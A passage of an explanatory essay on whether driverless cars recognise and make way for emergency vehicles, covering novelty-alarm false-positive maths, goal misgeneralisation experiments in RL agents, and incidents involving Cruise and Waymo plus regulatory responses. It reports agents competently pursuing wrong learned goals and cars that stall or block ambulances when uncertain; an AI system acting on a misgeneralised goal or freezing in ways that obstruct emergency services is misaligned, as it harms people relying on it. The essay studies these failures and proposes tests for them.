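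A score based on action values is more relevant to the car's decision than reconstruction error, which may be large only because of the sky. Such a score can measure how much several models differ on the value of "go". But the models can also all give the same wrong value, as they do when every ambulance in training waited at red.

Supporters of novelty detection can reply that an alarm only has to pick out scenes in which a wrong action is more likely than usual, not prove that the action is wrong. How useful the alarm is depends on how often it is right.

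### One alarm in 106

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of dangerous novelties and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of ordinary crossings. If one crossing in 10,000 contains such a novelty, the detector will on average produce 0.95 correct alarms in 10,000 crossings. It will also produce 0.01 × 9,999, or about 100, false ones. The probability that an alarm is correct is:

0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.0094

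About 1 alarm in 106 is correct. Ordinary crossings are so much more common than dangerous new situations that even an accurate detector produces many more false alarms than correct ones. A car that passes 50 traffic lights a day would have a false alarm every second day and meet a dangerous new situation about once in 200 days. To make half of the alarms correct, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 ordinary crossings to about 1 in 10,500.

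The published detectors are far from that level. At ACTI's false-alarm rate of 12.8 per cent, about 1 alarm in 1,350 would be correct. This comparison is rough because ACTI's rate is for single steps in simulated tasks, while our example counts whole crossings. A low false-alarm rate is harder to achieve per crossing than per step. A car that checks ten times a second makes 100 checks in a ten-second approach. If the checks were independent, each could have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.01 per cent to keep false alarms to 1 per cent of crossings. Successive frames are similar, so the real limit would be less strict.

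### Slowing down is cheap

A detector can still be useful when few of its alarms are correct, because a crash is much worse than a short delay. In the earlier example of the hidden side road, a needless look lost the agent 1 point and a crash lost it 1,000, so looking was the better choice whenever the chance of an ambulance was above 1 in 1,000. If 1 alarm in 106 is correct, the chance of danger after an alarm is nearly ten times that threshold.

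If we use the rewards from that example for any dangerous novelty, the average returns after an alarm are about 8.9 for slowing down to look, 0.5 for going and −1 for stopping. The car should slow down when the alarm goes off, even though it is almost always false. It shouldn't stop completely, because a hundred unnecessary stops would lose more reward than the one crash they might prevent.

However, the detector stops being worthwhile if it flags more than about 9.5 per cent of ordinary crossings. Over 10,000 crossings, it saves about 950 points by preventing crashes and loses 1 point for each false alarm. ACTI's rate of 12.8 per cent would be too high, while the 1 per cent in the example is well below the limit. Different penalties or a different frequency of danger would change this limit.

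On a real road, the penalty for slowing down may also be more than one point, because a driver behind the car may not expect it to brake at a green light. If the alarm calls a remote operator instead, the operator will receive about 105 false alarms for every correct one, and Mittag and colleagues warn that false alarms can train operators to disregard alerts. Slowing down automatically avoids this problem, but it helps only if the alarm comes early enough and the car can work out what to do once it has slowed down.

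### A fair test for a detector

To find out whether novelty detection works for driving, researchers could train a car without any emergency vehicles and fix the alarm threshold using ordinary crossings alone. They could then test it on four groups of scenes:

- new but ordinary crossings
- harmless oddities, such as balloons and strange shadows
- dangerous novelties, such as ambulances and police officers directing traffic
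- familiar crossings that the car handles badly

For each group of crossings, researchers should report how many set off an alarm and whether each alarm came in time for the car to stop before the line. They should also compare the detector with a car that slows down at random equally often. If the detector flags 1 per cent of ordinary crossings, random slowing would catch 1 per cent of the ambulances, so a detection rate well above that would be a real gain.

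As in the test of varied practice, people who didn't build the detector should choose the dangerous scenes. Mittag and colleagues recommend testing on kinds of disturbance the developers haven't had access to, since developers can tune a detector to any public set. If a detector caught ambulances only after its developers had tuned it on them, engineers would again need to think of each danger in advance.

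Engineers have to measure the false-alarm rate on real roads, because a simulator leaves out much of their harmless variety. They could do this safely by running the detector in cars with human drivers, without letting it control anything, and recording what the trained policy would have done at each alarm. If the policy would have crossed where the driver waited, the alarm probably pointed to a real problem. If both would have crossed at nearly every alarm, the detector would mostly be reacting to harmless novelties, such as balloons.

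## Does recognising an ambulance lead to the right action?

Even if the alarm works and the car detects in time that an ambulance is coming through the crossing, it still has to choose an action, and it may have learned the wrong rule in the simulator. There, "go on green" and "cross when the way is clear" earned the same rewards, because the way was clear whenever the light was green. The two rules lead to different actions only when the ambulance arrives.

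This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. A car with this fault would still drive smoothly, but it would pull out in front of the ambulance.

### The coin in the wrong place

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game by Cobbe and colleagues. The game gives a reward only for reaching the coin, which is always at the far right, so an agent that has learned to go to the coin gets the same reward as one that has learned only to go to the right-hand end.

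Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps. They then put the coin in a random reachable place and tested the agent without further training. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. The large number of training levels didn't prevent this, because they varied everything except the coin's position.

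An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its score needs a comparison. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested each agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that only runs and jumps to the right | 55.50% |
| Trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent using ACE, without human help | 65.42% |
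| Agent using ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The trained agent did less than four points better than a program that ignores the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think even this small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

ACE is a method from the researchers' company, Aligned AI. The agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward, then worked out two goals that would each explain its earlier rewards. It could pursue a mixture of the two, or show a person one picture for each and let the person choose. With our car, the person would choose whether it had earned its points for green lights or for clear crossings. One answer would be enough, but the car would first need pictures of a crossing where the two differ. The method is also proprietary, and the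 agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels.

### Which goal did the agent learn?

The agent might have learned to go right, or it might have learned to look for the wall at the end of the level, since the coin had always been next to it.

Langosco's agent has two networks. The actor picks the actions, and the critic estimates the return the agent can expect from its current state. Training uses these estimates to improve the actor. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for pictures with and without a coin, and the coin made no discernible difference. The estimates were much higher near the end wall than elsewhere, and highest just before it. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it carried on to the right in all 114 attempts. The actor and the critic had learned different wrong goals. An engineer who inspected a car's value estimates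 to find out what it was pursuing could therefore be misled.

The researchers also needed a way to distinguish a wrong goal from plain incompetence. Their definition compares two explanations of the agent's path:

probability of the path if the agent pursues some goal > probability of the path if it follows fixed reactions

If this holds and the agent earns little reward, the behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation. In a simple grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking steadily to the goal's old location was pursuing a goal. It gave only 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and wandered when it started elsewhere. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directed behaviour, but not what counts as low reward. This matters on a real street because people can disagree about how bad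 it is to delay an ambulance by half a minute.

### Recognised objects, wrong priorities

The coin experiment doesn't quite answer the question about the ambulance. The agent may have learned not to register the coin at all, just as Suau and colleagues' agents learned to ignore the coloured signal in their maze. If so, it failed to recognise the coin, and we can't tell what it would have done if it had recognised it.

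A second game that Langosco and colleagues built is better evidence. The agent moves through a maze collecting keys, each of which can open one chest, and is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. The test reversed this ratio, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

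This agent could evidently recognise both objects, because it used one to open the other. But it had learned how much each was worth in a world where keys were scarce. Similarly, a car could recognise every ambulance and still expect it to stop at red like any other vehicle.

It is also hard to predict which feature an agent will respond to. In another maze, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original goal in colour, in 89 per cent of 102 cases. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that their agents usually followed shape more than colour. Both teams used small networks and simple mazes, and their agents could earn full reward in training by following either feature.

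### How often the two goals must come apart

One remedy is to move the coin during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

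Other tasks need more variation in training. Langosco's team trained agents in a maze where a piece of cheese always lay in the top right corner, and the agents later ran there wherever the cheese was. When the team let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner during training, the agents still relied on its usual location unless the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of levels in which the right goal and the wrong one call for different actions. In two of their three games, ordinary random training produced the wrong goal until this share reached about 10 per cent. In the third, a share of 1 per cent was enough to prevent this.

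They also prove that training can fail to rule out the wrong goal when only a small share of levels separates it from the right one. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α is the share of levels that separate the two goals. An agent with the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so it loses at most α on average. Training never reaches the best possible average return exactly. If it stops within some distance ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, the trained agent can still have the wrong goal.

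Our car gets 10 points for crossing, −1 for stopping on green and −1,000 for a crash. Suppose a clearly visible ambulance comes through in one approach in 10,000. "Go on green" then averages about 9.9 points and "cross when the way is clear" about 10.0, a difference that noise in training could easily hide. If the ambulance comes in one approach in 10, the averages are −91 and 8.9, and noise is very unlikely to hide the difference.

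Engineers can safely exaggerate how often this ambulance appears because it is in plain view, unlike the silent one behind a building. The car can therefore learn to stop for it and still go at every ordinary green light.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend choosing levels by regret instead of sampling them at random. At the ambulance crossing, a car that goes loses 1,000 points where it could have lost 1, so its regret is 999. A program that selects levels with high regret will keep choosing that crossing until the car stops. The researchers prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum can't have the wrong goal in any level the program can produce. In practice, the best version of the method pursued the right goal even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished it from the wrong one.

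That version calculated the best possible return exactly, which is feasible in a small maze but hardly in traffic. When the program instead estimated that return from the agent's own best results, it did worse than random training in the game with keys and chests. The agent rarely got a high return by chance in the levels that mattered, so the program underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

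The method also assumes that the reward is right in rare cases. If the simulator gives points only for obeying the lights, the car will earn ten points for driving on green in front of the ambulance, and training it on more ambulances will strengthen the wrong rule.

### Learning after the mistake

Some researchers think these experiments exaggerate the danger, because the agents stop learning when the test begins. An agent that keeps learning acts, receives a reward and adjusts, so an unfamiliar situation soon becomes familiar. If the CoinRun agent had continued to receive rewards, it would have found that running to the end no longer brought a reward, and sooner or later that reaching the coin did.

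This argument works well for most everyday errors. If the car stops for a hot-air balloon, it loses a point and can do better next time. If a fleet shares its data, a thousand other cars can learn from one car's mistake.

It fails for mistakes that can't be undone, such as driving into the ambulance. It also fails if an agent is too cautious to ever try the action that would prove it wrong.

Learning on the road also needs a reward, and there is no simulator to calculate it. A collision is easy to detect, but when a stationary car delays an ambulance, the car's sensors may not show that anything went wrong. Under our reward, the car loses one point, the same as for any other stop at a green light. Someone has to find out about the delay, judge how serious it was and include it in the reward.

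The old goal may persist even when the new rewards are right. Brown and Young trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, for example a red cross. They then retrained most of the agents on a different object for another 3 million steps. Finally, they had the agents choose between pairs of objects, in 276 combinations that included colours and shapes absent from training. The retrained agents still valued features of the first object, even when those features had played no part in the retraining.

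The order of training mattered too. If both objects were red, the second stage strengthened the agents' preference for red, and they developed a much weaker preference for the new shape than they otherwise would have. A car that has learned "go on green" from a million crossings, and then practises with ambulances that appear only at green lights, might similarly learn to rely too much on the light. The experiment used tiny mazes, so this is speculation about cars. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history with good accuracy. If something similar worked for driving, engineers could find a wrong goal before it caused a crash.

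### Why real cars are an imperfect test

No company uses a purely reward-trained agent on public roads. Commercial driverless cars combine learned parts with programmed ones, and people can assist from a control room, so a failure may come from a camera, a prediction, a hand-written rule or a slow answer from an operator. In their accounts of the incidents below, Cruise and Waymo do not explain which part of the software made the decision.

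These incidents are therefore imperfect tests of what an agent learns from rewards, but they show whether a vehicle that can recognise an ambulance or fire engine will also get out of its way.

### The Cruise collision

On 17 August 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi with a passenger entered an intersection in San Francisco on a green light and collided with a fire truck on an emergency call. The truck was coming along the cross street, where the light was red, and had moved into the oncoming lane to get past it.

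Cruise reported the next day, in *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* (2023), that the car had identified the truck almost as soon as it came into view, and the siren as soon as it stood out from the background noise. The car recognised the risk of a collision and braked, but too late to avoid it. Buildings at the corner hide the cross street until a vehicle is very close to the intersection. According to Cruise, the truck's path was also harder to predict because it was in the oncoming lane.

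This is nearly the crossing from our example, and the car had plenty of experience with emergency vehicles. Cruise counted more than 168,000 interactions with them in the first seven months of 2023, or about 800 a day. It did not say what counts as an interaction, or how many involved a vehicle on the wrong side of the road behind a building. The car was familiar with fire trucks, but probably much less so with one in that position.

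The problem seems to have been that Cruise's car recognised the danger too late to do much about it. Nothing in Cruise's account suggests that the car had learned the wrong goal, and a car that had learned only "go on green" would not have braked.

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 kilometres an hour and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Even if it reacts instantly, it needs about 10 metres to stop, so it can't stop in time if the fire truck comes into view when the car is 8 metres from the truck's path. At 20 kilometres an hour, it would need less than 3 metres. The right response would have been to slow down on hearing the siren, before the truck came into view. Cruise did not disclose how long before the collision its car heard the siren, or what the car did in that time, so we can't tell whether it missed a chance to slow down earlier.

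### Fifteen hundred cars waiting for an answer

In the Cruise collision, more caution would probably have helped. Two years later, in the same city, caution itself caused the harm.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the city's largest operator of driverless taxis, had prepared its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But a car could also ask a person to confirm that its choice was safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests for confirmation rose sharply, a backlog formed, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

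SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported more severe disruption, with more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars directly obstructed the emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

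Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He explained that driverless cars generally stop and request help when uncertain, and called the result an "operational management failure".

Asking human operators for help can work for years and then fail within hours if requests start arriving faster than the operators can answer them. Suppose a company's operators can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five, so every car gets an answer almost at once. If a power cut raises the number to 40 a minute, the queue grows by 20 each minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 30 minutes.

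The theoretical results on asking for help concern the total number of questions asked over a long period, but here the timing of the questions mattered more. All the cars met the same unusual situation at once, so they all became uncertain just when the operators were busiest.

According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stopped robotaxis also blocked others, so operators may have needed to free them in a particular order. An operator who deals with each car separately can't easily do that.

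Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It has begun to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but the cars will also make more of these decisions alone. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode shows a need to regulate how operators use remote assistance.

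At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption and reported changes to its software, its hotline training and the way it ranks urgent problems. Its representatives declined to say how many remote operators it has per car, or how long its cars had blocked traffic. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how large a surge the company could handle today.

### The ambulance in Austin

In 2026, a Waymo car got in the way of police and ambulances responding to a deadly shooting on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* describes a bystander's video of the car standing in the road while an ambulance tries to get through. The car inches forward but doesn't clear the way. A police officer appears to speak to the company through the car's loudspeaker, then gets in and drives it away.

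Waymo replied that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to make room, and that a nearby officer had helped. The two descriptions may both be accurate, since a car making a slow U-turn can block more of a street than one that stays in its lane. If Waymo is right, the car recognised the ambulance and tried to make room for it, but the U-turn was a poor way to do so.

The delay seems to have done no harm this time. Robert Luckritz, who heads the local ambulance service, said his crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and he did not believe the car had affected any patient. He also raised his concerns with the company.

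The car in our example could always stop safely for one point, but stopping does harm if it blocks the ambulance. In that case, braking alone fails as a fallback, however well the car recognises the ambulance.

A Waymo car in Atlanta made the opposite mistake, according to John Nohinek, a lawyer who follows such cases. He told CBS News that it drove past emergency vehicles into an active crime scene with a passenger on board.

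### The regulators respond

On 8 July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, administrator of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to the developers of driverless cars. He described "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers over the preceding months (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

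Morrison rejected the idea that these are rare or extreme "edge cases". He called the inability to detect such scenes and respond properly a "functional insufficiency". He also announced meetings with the developers before the end of the month to hear their solutions. The letter sets no new penalties, though he wrote that the agency would continue to use its enforcement powers.

Cruise's figure supports him, because a fleet that meets emergency vehicles 800 times a day can't treat them as rare. But a developer could fairly answer that many of the particular situations are rare even though emergency vehicles are common. A fire truck on the wrong side of the road behind a building may be one of them.

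The letter also groups together two different faults. A car that drives through flares may not have recognised them, while a car that stops in front of an ambulance may have recognised it but chosen the wrong action. These faults need different repairs, and NHTSA gives no count of either.

Meanwhile, the agency is helping the industry grow. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied the letter, lists rules that the agency has loosened and announces work on the first major federal safety guidance for these vehicles since 2017. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), a review by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that on 30 July NHTSA allowed Zoox to put up to 2,500 robotaxis a year on the road for two years. The same day, NHTSA opened a consultation that covers encounters with emergency workers and remote assistance. A bill in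 Congress would go further by requiring emergency hotlines, coordination with the emergency services and enforceable performance standards.

New state regulations in Texas will require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). California's AB 1777 law governs how driverless cars and emergency workers interact. San Francisco officials expect Waymo to comply with the law's rules on communication and on geofences, the digital map boundaries that mark an emergency scene.

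A geofence gives the car information that its trials didn't, when the car needs it. If a dispatcher has already closed the street, the car doesn't have to interpret smoke and flares. This should help at long incidents, such as a large fire, but it can't help with the first ambulance on its way there, because nobody has drawn the boundary yet. In Austin, a dispatcher would have had less than a minute to draw it.

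### What the companies can show

The companies have evidence on their side. Waymo cites more than 100 million driverless miles and a record of improving road safety. Its cars got through thousands of dark intersections during a crisis, and it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its vehicles. Cruise's cars presumably handled most of their 168,000 encounters without trouble. Human drivers also freeze in front of ambulances, and Morrison's letter mentions that they can face fines and even jail for it.

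Driverless cars could well be safer than people overall and still be worse at making way for a fire truck. Miles driven and crashes avoided are measured across all driving, and emergency scenes are a small part of it. A car can also block an ambulance without hitting another vehicle, in which case it won't appear in the crash statistics.

The success rate is also hard to calculate. Waymo reports that its cars crossed 7,000 dark signals, but not how many they stopped at to wait for help. Without that second number, 7,000 crossings could be a very good performance or a mediocre one.

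### Separating recognition from response

Researchers could find out how many of a trained car's failures come from poor recognition by running it through the same simulated emergencies twice, once with its own sensors and once with perfect information about where every emergency vehicle is and where it is heading. If the car fails in 100 emergencies with its own sensors and in only ten with perfect information, better recognition and prediction would solve most of the problem. If it still fails in 80, it has learned the wrong response.

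The test should include several situations that the car has not practised, such as an ambulance on the wrong side of the road, one waiting behind the car at a red light, and one parked at the kerb with its lights off. The car should cross the stop line to let the ambulance behind it pass, and drive normally past the parked one. A car that has learned to brake for every ambulance would fail this test, but would pass one that contained only crossing traffic.

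To look for a wrong goal, researchers could train several cars, varying only how often ambulances cross on red, from never to one approach in 10. If the cars reliably give way only when the rate is about 10 per cent, as in the mazes, occasional ambulances in the simulator are not enough. If one in 1,000 is enough, goal misgeneralisation is a minor worry for driving, at least for events engineers have anticipated.

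Companies could publish a record of every encounter on the road between their self-driving cars and an emergency vehicle on a call. Each record would need to show when the car first detected the emergency vehicle, when the car began to respond, and how many seconds it delayed the emergency vehicle, if any. Traffic cameras could measure the delays that human drivers cause on the same streets.

There are enough encounters to make such records informative. If a fleet had 168,000 comparable encounters without one serious failure, statisticians could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of such failures was below about 1 in 56,000. That calculation assumes that failures are independent, but in the San Francisco power cut hundreds of cars failed together for the same reason. Regulators would therefore also need to test the whole fleet, with all the cars meeting the same emergency at once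 and the operators having to keep up.
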